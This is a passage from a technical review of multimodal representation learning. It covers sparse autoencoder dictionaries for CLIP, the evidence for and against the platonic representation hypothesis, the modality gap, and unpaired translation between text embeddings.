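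To avoid this problem, they keep the two dictionaries separate and pair each text atom with one image atom so that the pairs correlate as closely as possible overall. They then renumber the text atoms to match their image partners. The next table compares this method with three SAEs that use one dictionary for both modalities. All the models have the same number of parameters and were trained on CC3M, a collection of web images and captions. The first figure is the percentage of MSCOCO images whose own caption ranks first when images and captions are compared by their *codes*, and the second is ImageNet accuracy.

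| Model | Shared dictionary | With iso-energy penalty | With group-sparse penalty | Separate, then matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.1, 15.7 | 4.7, 13.0 | 7.1, 26.6 | 16.0, 25.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.2, 38.9 | 16.8, 39.4 | 14.2, 45.0 | 22.6, 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.9, 18.7 | 9.2, 18.9 | 10.1, 34.3 | 21.0, 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.5, 50.9 | 27.1, 50.3 | 23.7, 53.9 | 27.4, 42.4 |

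Separate dictionaries are clearly better for caption search with the smaller models. With OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, they beat an ordinary shared dictionary by 0.9 points in caption search, less than the variation between training runs, and their classification accuracy is 8.5 points lower. If image and text directions differed substantially in that model, a shared dictionary should have done worse at both tasks. The result fits Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that deleting unimodal atoms barely changed recall in the same model. The two papers agree less well on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, where separate dictionaries had their largest advantage in search but bimodal atoms had most of the bridge score even without a penalty.

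For the iso-energy column, Lee and colleagues combined the penalty with an encoder that keeps the 32 largest activations, and the penalty changed little. Dhimoïla and colleagues' full method uses matching pursuit instead, so the column is not a test of that method.

The group-sparse penalty comes from Kaushik and colleagues. For an image code $z$ and a caption code $w$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \sum_k \sqrt{z_k^2 + w_k^2}$$

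If an image and its caption both activate the same atom at strength 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, compared with 2 if they activate different atoms. Kaushik and colleagues also give images and texts separate bias vectors, which the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back afterwards. These biases can absorb the modality offsets, which removes the advantage the split dictionary had in the toy example. They report more bimodal atoms and fewer unused ones than with ordinary SAEs, for both CLIP and CLAP, which embeds audio and text. They also use random masking during training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty or the biases alone.

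### How much depends on the dictionary method

Dhimoïla and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the dictionary method affects the split. They trained several common types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they make the code sparse, on the same CLIP embeddings and calculated the alignment ratio for each.

| Type of SAE | 4,096 atoms, about 20 active | 32,768 atoms, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
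| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with alignment penalty | 4.23 | 2.69 |

Without any penalty, the ratio varies from 0.33 to 2.71 for the same model, so the SAE determines whether most of the similarity between images and captions seems to come from unimodal or bimodal atoms. Four of the five unpenalised types have a higher ratio in the larger setting. The toy example gives a reason to expect this, because saving one active atom matters less when more are allowed, but the dictionary size also changed.

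The proportion of unimodal atoms therefore depends mostly on the dictionary, whereas the constant component of each modality comes from the model, since simple averages reveal it without an SAE. The offset that Zhang and colleagues measured without SAEs varied somewhat with object class, which is some evidence that concept directions differ between images and text. That variation was modest on MSCOCO, so large differences between paired atoms need to be checked against the offset before they are treated as differences in meaning.

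*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's own training, which avoids having to choose a separate dictionary, and obtains mostly bimodal features. The contrastive loss favours such features because image-only ones don't contribute to its scores. The result shows that features can be both sparse and shared. It doesn't show that an ordinary CLIP model already contains the same features, because the sparsity changes what the model learns.

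## The platonic representation hypothesis and its evidence

CLIP learns from images paired with their captions, so some agreement between its two encoders is expected. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models can reach such agreement without paired training. They claim that vision models trained without captions and language models trained without images increasingly agree on which inputs are similar as both get larger. They conjecture that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the *platonic representation* after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind our sensations.

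The claim concerns similarities between items, so the two models don't need a common space. Let $x_i$ be a photo and $y_i$ its caption. A vision model $f$ and a language model $g$ each produce a table of dot products, called a *kernel*:

$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j), \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = g(y_i)\cdot g(y_j)$$

If the vision model places a photo of a dog closer to a photo of a wolf than to a photo of a boat, and the language model does the same with their captions, the two kernels agree on those items. The hypothesis predicts that this agreement grows with scale.

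### Images and texts as observations of one world

Huh and colleagues describe images and texts as *projections* of one underlying world. A photo of a dog running along a beach records the event in pixels, and a caption records it in words. A model that learns the statistics of either images or text also learns something about the events behind them.

They make this precise for an idealised world of discrete events. A contrastive model receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or at random moments. The best possible model gives observations $a$ and $b$ the dot product

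$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. The logarithm is their *pointwise mutual information*. If dogs make up 10% of observations, leashes 2%, and dog-leash pairs 1% of nearby pairs, the two occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is 1.61. For unrelated observations it is 0.

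If every event has exactly one image and one text, and no two events share either, then images and texts are two sets of names for the same events, with the same co-occurrence probabilities. A model trained on the images and a model trained on the texts will therefore learn the same kernel, apart from the constant. Photos and captions don't meet this one-to-one condition, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

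Huh and colleagues ran a small test on real data using colour. They counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs and arranged the colours by these counts. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between their embeddings in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the layout of human colour perception.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives reasons to expect convergence outside the idealised world. The more tasks a model must solve, the fewer representations can serve all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these representations, while small ones may learn different approximations. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which makes it less likely that two large models fit the same data in unrelated ways. These arguments are most convincing for models with similar tasks. They apply to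 a language model and a vision model only to the extent that predicting text and analysing images require the same information.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measure agreement with the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For each item $i$, let $N_{\text{img}}(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose images the vision model finds most similar to its image, and $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ the $k$ whose captions the language model finds most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap of these lists:

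$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

The following invented example has five items and $k = 2$, and lists the nearest neighbour first. The vision model gives more weight to the setting, while the language model gives more weight to the subject.

| Item | Nearest by image | Nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach | boat by a beach, dog on a sofa | dog on a sofa, cat on a sofa | 1 of 2 |
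| dog on a sofa | cat on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a beach, cat on a sofa | 2 of 2 |
| cat on a sofa | dog on a sofa, car in a street | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 1 of 2 |
| boat by a beach | dog on a beach, car in a street | car in a street, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |
| car in a street | boat by a beach, cat on a sofa | boat by a beach, dog on a sofa | 1 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. The order within a list doesn't matter. With $k = 1$, only the cat and the car have the same neighbour in both lists, so the score is 0.4. Random lists would give $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.25 for $k = 1$, so a score of 0.7 on five items is not far above chance.

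### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues computed the score with $k = 10$ on 1,024 images and captions from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, image classifiers and CLIP's image encoder, in several sizes. For each pair of language and vision models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

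The similarity between language and vision models' representations increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Similarity was also higher for better vision models. CLIP's image encoder, which was trained with captions, had a higher similarity score than the other vision models, but its score fell after further training on image classification.

The scores reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. That is about 16 times the chance level of 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

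They chose this measure after a standard alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. CKA takes all similarities into account, and they argue that it may not matter exactly how dissimilar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. This argument is reasonable, but the main evidence still comes from a measure they adopted after another had largely failed to show the trend.

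The most important reservation in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that one modality may hold information that the other lacks. For example, a description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and an image can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper therefore suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agreement between models' representations can rise only to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. In a preliminary test, agreement rose when the language models received longer captions of the same images, as expected if missing information limits it. The paper also notes that highly specialised systems might not converge, and that researchers' shared preferences and hardware could make models similar for reasons unrelated to reality.

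### Calibration against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examine how much apparent convergence would arise between unrelated models. One of the measures they test is CKA, which centres the two kernels, treats each as a long list of numbers, and takes the cosine between the lists:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{\text{img}}(i,j)\,\bar K_{\text{text}}(i,j)}{\lVert\bar K_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert\bar K_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

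Wide embeddings raise CKA even when the models have nothing in common. If a space has many more dimensions than there are items, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each kernel has large values on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and any two such kernels look alike. For $n$ items represented by independent Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, the expected CKA is about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 in 4,096. Real embeddings vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline without removing it. Larger language models tend to have wider embeddings, so chance agreement rises with scale. The neighbour score avoids this because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

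Depth adds another bias. Keeping the best of all layer pairs favours lucky values, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling the items of one model and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Let $\tau$ be a threshold that at most 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score $s$ then becomes

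$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 shrinks to 0.17, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 shrinks only to 0.14.

Applying the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models in the original setup reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how far apart the embeddings remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only small distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

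Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, in which models converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry. They regard it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since a shared geometry implies shared neighbourhoods but is not required for them. The remaining correlation of 0.45 suggests that the global trend is still present but much weaker than it seemed. The correction hardly affects the neighbour score, on which Huh and colleagues based their case.

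### Larger collections, newer models and better captions

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items make up about 1% of the collection, so they may not be very local. If a collection has only two pictures of lighthouses, any competent model will list each as a neighbour of the other. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pairs.

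With DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for one neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of same-modality models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the cross-modal score stayed stable as the collection grew. Stronger language models also lost their advantage with ten neighbours among a million items, but regained it with the nearest 1%.

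Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not a fine-grained representation. In their view, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration is also coarse. A score of 0.008 among 15 million items is about 12,000 times the chance level (they report 800, which is the figure for one million items). But they argue that agreement above chance is not enough, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

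Poor captions could account for part of the drop. The 15 million pairs come from LAION, where captions are web text of uneven quality. A misleading caption puts an item in the wrong place in every language model's embedding space, so two language models can still align with each other, and the same-modality comparison doesn't rule out this explanation. However, the score also dropped sharply in a collection of a million Wikipedia pairs, where the captions come from the same source as the queries.

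Koepke and colleagues tested whether fuller descriptions would improve cross-modal agreement by generating captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. One of their measures is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Cross-modal RSA was only 51–58% as high as RSA between vision models. For CKA, which the strongest directions dominate, the figure was 83–92%. Cross-modal RSA peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. These results support their view that the shared structure is coarse.

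Their evidence is less clear for the claim that the models disagree mainly in how they order items within a category. Within single ImageNet classes, cross-modal RSA reached 77–85% of the vision level. Between class averages, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By these figures, the models agree about as well within classes as between them.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend, using 55 models in all. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction.

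In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak trend to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several datasets, again with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. The table gives the correlation between the neighbour score and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
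| CC3M, short and synthetic | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and human-written | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The correlation on DOCCI remained after calibration. It also remained when a language model shortened the captions, so caption length alone doesn't explain it. The correlation with accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, was 0.73, but the correlation with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, was not significant. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

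With only 21 models, the difference between datasets is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the correlation are about 0.03 to 0.74 for WIT and 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI. The result also doesn't fully resolve whether recent models continue the trend set by older ones, which Koepke and colleagues tested. Herbst and colleagues' models include older and weaker families such as BLOOMZ, which could produce most of the correlation even if agreement has levelled off among the strongest models.

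On MSCOCO and DOCCI, DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored above 0.3 with separately trained text-embedding models. The image and text encoders of CLIP and of SigLIP2 scored lower, even though each pair was trained together. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer jointly trained model, scored higher. Pairs of models from the same modality reached about 0.5, which is a more realistic standard than 1 for judging these scores.

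The neighbour score depends on comparisons within each modality, which CLIP's loss leaves out, so CLIP's lower score doesn't mean that it is worse at matching images with captions than two separately trained models.

### Whether a linear map can exist

Two spaces can have different coordinates and still hold the same information, for example if one is a rotation of the other. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map connects existing vision and language representations, and that scale won't change this because the mismatch comes from the data.

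Let $v_i$ be the vector for concept $i$ in a vision model and $w_i$ the vector for the same concept in a language model. If $v_i \cdot v_j = w_i \cdot w_j$ for all pairs, there is a linear map that takes each $v_i$ to $w_i$ and preserves distances. A linear map of any kind exists exactly when every linear relation among the $v_i$ also holds among the $w_i$:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

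For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the vision model, the same equation must hold in the language model.

Gideoni and colleagues first show that image and text models can give different cosine similarities for the same pair of items. Two MSCOCO photos of small birds on branches have a cosine of −0.06 in DINOv3, but their captions have a cosine of 0.97 in a text-embedding model. For about 2% of pairs, the image and caption cosines differ by more than 0.4. They also computed the root-mean-square difference between two models' cosines over the same pairs. The table gives this difference as a multiple of 0.05, the value for two closely related text models.

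| Models compared | Difference in cosines |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

They emphasise that the difference is about three times as large across modalities as within one. But the last two rows compare models of the same modality, and those differences are more than three times as large as the cross-modal one. This is probably because CLIP's embeddings lie in narrow cones, which raises the cosines even of unrelated inputs. The measure doesn't remove such differences in average cosine, so it can't isolate what images and captions don't share.

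The second test uses analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Gideoni and colleagues collected about 5 to 10 images for each of 746 words and tested 15,455 analogies. Every text-embedding model ranked the right answer in the top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the condition for a linear map can't hold.

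That conclusion goes too far because the theorem concerns exact relations, and the measured analogies are approximate. A base-size vision transformer outputs 768 numbers, so the vectors for 746 words can be linearly independent. If they are, they satisfy no exact relation that the text vectors could violate, and a linear map from vision to text exists for these words. Some of the words, such as "unreasonable", are also hard to illustrate, and all five sample images for Oman come from the chief of the National Guard Bureau.

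Gideoni and colleagues tested whether a map learned from some concepts works for others. They removed five concepts, including zebras and pizza, from the image-caption pairs and trained a linear layer to connect a frozen image classifier to GPT-2, a small language model. The captioner named the removed concepts in 1.2% of test images, compared with 84.0% after training on all the data. More complex connecting layers reached at most 2.2%. A version of LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, reached 21.5% when trained without the five concepts and 87.3% when trained with them. Stricter filtering roughly halved the 21.5%, so some examples of the concepts may have remained in its training data.

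These results show that ordinary training doesn't find a map that extends to new concepts, but such a map may still exist, because an unrestricted layer can fit its training captions in many ways that fail elsewhere. The claim that the problem will persist at any scale depends on the argument about missing information, which Huh and colleagues had already accepted as a limit on agreement. Gideoni and colleagues grant that weaker versions of the hypothesis, with partial agreement, probably hold. The two sides mainly differ on how much the limit matters.

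### When convergence is provable

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models must converge. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) learns similar embeddings for two related inputs, called a positive pair. An extra term in the loss stops it from giving every input the same embedding.

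Suppose the world has finitely many states, each modality assigns every state its own distinct observation, and any two states form a positive pair equally often in both modalities. The two models then have the same training problem, apart from the names of the states. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, the trained embeddings can differ only by a rotation.

For one common type of loss, the solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix $K$ that records how often positive pairs connect each two states. It is unique up to rotation if there is a gap $\delta$ between the last eigenvalue used and the next one. When the positive pairs of the two modalities differ, the root-mean-square distance between the embeddings after the best rotation is at most

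$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2\rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The theory implies that the choice of positive pairs matters a lot. Two captions that different people wrote for one scene share only the scene, and Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs *good views*. Two fragments of one caption also share its wording, so a model may use part of its embedding to represent that wording, which no image model can match. If every dimension has a variance of one in both models, each dimension used this way adds at least 2 to the squared distance between their embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, has the same weakness because it relates the beginning of a document to its continuation.

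They tested this on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, using DINOv2 as the vision model.

| Text model | Training data | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 900 million samples | 0.111 |
| CLIP's text encoder | image-caption pairs | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | trillions of words of general text | 0.154 |
| JEPA with good views, 109 million parameters | 900 million samples | 0.184 |

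The JEPA with the highest score has about 660 times fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-72B, so size alone does not determine agreement. Its training texts all describe web images, which suits a test on captions, but the next-token model trained on the same texts did much worse. The training objective therefore seems to matter. However, although the JEPA receives no images, its training pairs depend on which texts describe the same thing. Knowing that two captions belong to the same scene is a kind of visual information that an ordinary language model doesn't receive.

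The theorem doesn't guarantee the score of 0.184. DINOv2 learns from bad views by Balestriero and LeCun's definition, because its pairs are crops of one photograph. Captions also don't meet the theorem's requirement that they determine the whole state of a scene. The theorem is compatible with Gideoni and colleagues' argument, because it proves convergence only when the missing-information problem doesn't arise.

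### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models agree because they encode the same attributes. They write the representation of an item $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X)) + \eta$$

The vector $Z(X)$ has a 1 for each attribute the item has and a 0 for the others. It depends only on the item, so all models share it. Each model has its own directions for the attributes (the columns of $A$), its own weights $M(X)$ for how strongly each attribute counts, and its own noise $\eta$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

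If two items each have ten equally weighted attributes and share five of them, their cosine similarity is about 0.5 in any model whose attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and whose noise is small. Items that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every such model. The exact distances also depend on the weights and the noise, which differ between models. This would explain why neighbourhoods agreed after calibration but distances did not.

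Bangachev and colleagues support this account with sparse autoencoders, whose codes usually agreed more across models than the original embeddings did. This result fits the idea of shared attributes, but other explanations could fit it too. Herbst and colleagues found that for most models, agreement stayed the same or rose slightly when they kept only the leading principal components that hold 40% of the variance, and that about 100 dimensions captured most of it. Discarding weak directions can therefore preserve or increase agreement without any sparse attributes. In Bangachev and colleagues' tests, subtracting each model's mean embedding and rescaling also consistently increased agreement.

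If noise comes from scarce training data, models should agree more about common items. Bangachev and colleagues found that agreement between language models and text-embedding models rose with the frequency of English words, in a pattern consistent with noise that shrinks as one over the square root of the frequency. Both kinds of model work with text, so this experiment doesn't test agreement between text and images.

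They also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of why wider models agree more. A wider model can place its attribute directions closer to right angles, which reduces accidental overlap, so the greater agreement could be genuine. They found that dictionary directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but raw embeddings were not. This is a fair challenge to an explanation based on random matrices, but a weaker one to the calibration, which shuffles the models' real embeddings to measure how much agreement their shapes produce by chance.

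### What a pattern of similarities leaves open

Even perfect agreement between kernels would not establish what the representations are about. A kernel records how items relate to each other, and many different sets of things can have the same relations. Rotating or reflecting all of a model's embeddings leaves every dot product unchanged. In the colour experiment, Huh and colleagues had to find the best rotation and reflection before comparing the arrangement from text or pixels with human perception. If an arrangement of colours were symmetrical, its distances would fit equally well with red and green swapped.

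The neighbour score also depends on people having paired each image with its caption. Shuffling the captions would leave each model's internal structure unchanged but reduce the score to chance. The score therefore shows that the two structures match under that pairing, not that the language model's representation of "dog" refers to dogs.

One answer is that real structures are irregular enough to determine the matching by themselves. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the finer structure of two modalities' embeddings can identify the rotation between them, though means and covariances alone can't. Using unpaired images and captions, they matched their text model to a vision model and used the match to classify images into 100 ImageNet categories. The right category was among the top five 64% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so the similarities contain a good deal of information about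 which text belongs to which image.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the procedure only links one model's representation to another's. The link to actual dogs still comes from the cameras and writers that produced the data. How serious the objection is depends on what the hypothesis claims. Huh and colleagues allow a reading in which "events" are only labels that connect observations, without further physical meaning. The shared reality is then just the statistics of those labels, and convergence requires only matching kernels. But they also suggest that language models could gain some visual grounding without any paired data, which needs more than matching similarities. They acknowledge that a language model can't process raw images just by having a representation similar to a vision model's. Something still has to connect the two representations, such as a map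 learned from examples or from irregularities in their structure.

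## How a modality gap can coexist with convergence

The modality gap is a separation between images and captions in a shared space. The platonic representation hypothesis concerns whether the images are arranged among themselves in the same pattern as the captions. A gap is compatible with this kind of convergence because two sets of points can have exactly the same pattern and still be far apart.

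### One pattern in two places

Suppose a model places four photos and their captions at these points in a plane:

| Item | Photo | Caption | Nearest photo, and nearest caption by distance | Nearest caption by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 1) | (0, −1) | wolf | boat |
| wolf | (5, 3) | (0, 1) | dog | ship |
| boat | (1, 5) | (−4, 3) | ship | ship |
| ship | (3, 5) | (−2, 3) | boat | boat |

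Each caption lies at its photo's position plus (−5, −2). The dog photo is 5.4 from its own caption and only 2 from the wolf photo, so the gap is large. But the captions are exactly as far from each other as their photos are.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares lists of neighbours that each come from a single modality, so it never uses the distance between a photo and a caption. With Euclidean distances and one neighbour per item, the score here is 1. Rotating all the captions together wouldn't change it either. Suppose $y_i = Qx_i + t$ for every item, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and $t$ is any fixed vector. Then

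$$\|y_i - y_j\| = \|Q(x_i - x_j)\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

The offset $t$ cancels in the subtraction, and $Q$ preserves lengths. Such a change, called a *rigid motion*, also leaves CKA unchanged, because CKA subtracts the means and a rotation preserves dot products.

Cosine similarity is an exception because it measures angles at the origin. The offset in the table puts the origin between the captions for the dog and the wolf, which now point in opposite directions. The cosine-based score is therefore only 0.5, although no distance differs. The dot product shows when this can happen:

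$$(x_i + t)\cdot(x_j + t) = x_i \cdot x_j + t \cdot x_i + t \cdot x_j + \|t\|^2$$

The offset $t$ can change the ranking of item $i$'s neighbours only through the term $t \cdot x_j$. If $t$ is at right angles to the differences in content between candidates, this term is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change. For a ranking by cosine similarity to stay the same, the vectors must also have equal lengths.

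Embeddings of length one meet both conditions if the offset $t$ is exactly constant. Since $x$ and $x + t$ both have length one, $x \cdot t = -\|t\|^2/2$, which is the same for every item. The exception therefore matters for raw vectors of varying length, for offsets that are only roughly constant, and for embeddings that are rescaled after the mean is subtracted.

### What the gap says about the hypothesis

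Mean-centring reduces the distance between CLIP's image and text means from 0.82 to 0 without changing the distance between any two images or any two captions. These distances provide the same evidence about convergence with or without the offset between the means, so the offset neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' theory also defines the ideal kernel only up to a constant. Shifting embeddings by a vector $t$ at right angles to all of them adds such a constant, $\|t\|^2$, to every dot product between them.

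The modality gap isn't defined for two separately trained models, because the axes of a vision model have no relation to those of a language model, and the two models often have different numbers of dimensions.

Differences that no rigid motion can remove are relevant to the hypothesis. A rotation can remove some differences in covariance or concept directions, but not others. It changes the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most, but not the amount of variation along each. It also changes the direction for "dog", but not the angle between the directions for "dog" and "wolf". The table shows whether a rigid motion could remove each of the differences that earlier experiments measured in CLIP.

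| Measured difference | Can a rigid motion remove it? |
|---|---|
| The image and text means are 0.82 apart | Yes, by a translation |
| After centring, neighbour distances still identify the modality 99% of the time | Possibly, if one set is a rotated copy of the other |
| The image and text atoms for "baseball" have a cosine of 0.58 | Possibly, if one rotation fits all concepts |
| The cosine of two photos typically differs from that of their captions by about 0.15 | No |
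| The neighbour lists of the image and text encoders overlap only in part | No |

The last two rows, from Gideoni and colleagues and from Herbst and colleagues, are direct evidence that the two patterns differ. The rows on centring and atoms are less clear. One could clarify them by fitting the best rotation between centred images and centred captions on half of the pairs, then measuring the remaining mismatch on the other half.

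### What a map shows beyond a neighbour score

A perfect neighbour score can leave most of the arrangement of items undetermined. If the score uses only each item's nearest neighbour, the captions for the boat and the ship could move together to any distant place and the score would still be 1. But if one rotation and one translation map every photo to its caption, the distance between any two photos must equal the distance between their captions, even when the items are unrelated.

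A linear map shows less because it can stretch some directions more than others. If it triples distances that depend on the setting and leaves those that depend on the subject unchanged, the nearest neighbour of a dog on a beach may change from a dog in another setting to a boat on the same beach. So a successful linear map shows that one space contains the other's information in a simple form, but not that the two spaces have the same similarities. A nonlinear network shows even less because it can rearrange the points.

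In every case, the map has to work on items that weren't used to fit it.

A map can also be tested on details that common alignment scores miss. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) compared separately trained vision and language models on SugarCrepe, a dataset that pairs each photo with a correct caption and a slightly altered one. Four alignment measures, including CKA and a neighbour-based score, were clearly higher for correct captions than for unrelated ones. But they were almost as high for captions with a small change, such as one object replaced.

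### Translating between text encoders without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, propose a strong version of the platonic hypothesis. It claims that if two models share a modality and a training objective, one can learn to translate between their embeddings without matched pairs. Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks to map both models' embeddings into a common space and back. It also trains a network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translator to make them indistinguishable. Other loss terms penalize changes to an embedding after a round trip and changes to the similarities between texts.

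In most experiments, each of the two encoders embedded one million passages, with no passage in both sets. Jha and colleagues then translated the embeddings of new texts and checked whether the closest embedding in the target space belonged to the same text. Three of their encoders share a base model, and the embeddings from those three match almost perfectly without translation, so the table's first three rows cover only text encoders with different base models.

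| Translation | Candidates | Share of texts matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Between text encoders, on passages like those in training | 8,192 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Between text encoders, on tweets | 800 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Between text encoders, on medical records | 8,192 | 0.01–0.60 |
| From text encoders into CLIP's text embeddings | 8,192 | 0.00–0.35 |
| From CLIP's text embeddings into text encoders | 8,192 | 0.00–0.72 |

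The results on familiar text are strong evidence that text encoders share a pattern, but the drop on medical records shows that the learned translation doesn't hold throughout the embedding space. Training is also unreliable, as only 3 of 15 runs with different base models reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed.

Jha and colleagues also used captions to search for images, after embedding the captions with the text encoder Granite and translating the embeddings into CLIP's space. The right image was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own text encoder and 0.3% by chance. The translator never received an image. The link to images came from CLIP's training on paired images and text, so the result is not evidence that text models converge with vision models on their own.

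These experiments also show that a high cosine similarity can be misleading. When vec2vec translated embeddings from Granite to the encoder GTE, its output had a cosine of 0.87 with the correct embedding. A baseline had a cosine of 0.85 but produced almost no correct matches. Most of that similarity probably comes from a component that all GTE embeddings share.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removes this component first, by subtracting each encoder's mean. The means make up roughly 30–70% of the length of the embeddings, so a large constant component isn't specific to models with two modalities. The method then has four steps:

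1. Group each encoder's texts into 20 clusters.
2. Pair the clusters of the two encoders so that their similarities to one another agree as well as possible.
3. Use these clusters as landmarks to find texts in the two sets that probably have similar meanings, and fit a rotation to them.
4. Apply the rotation, find closer matches and refit, many times over.

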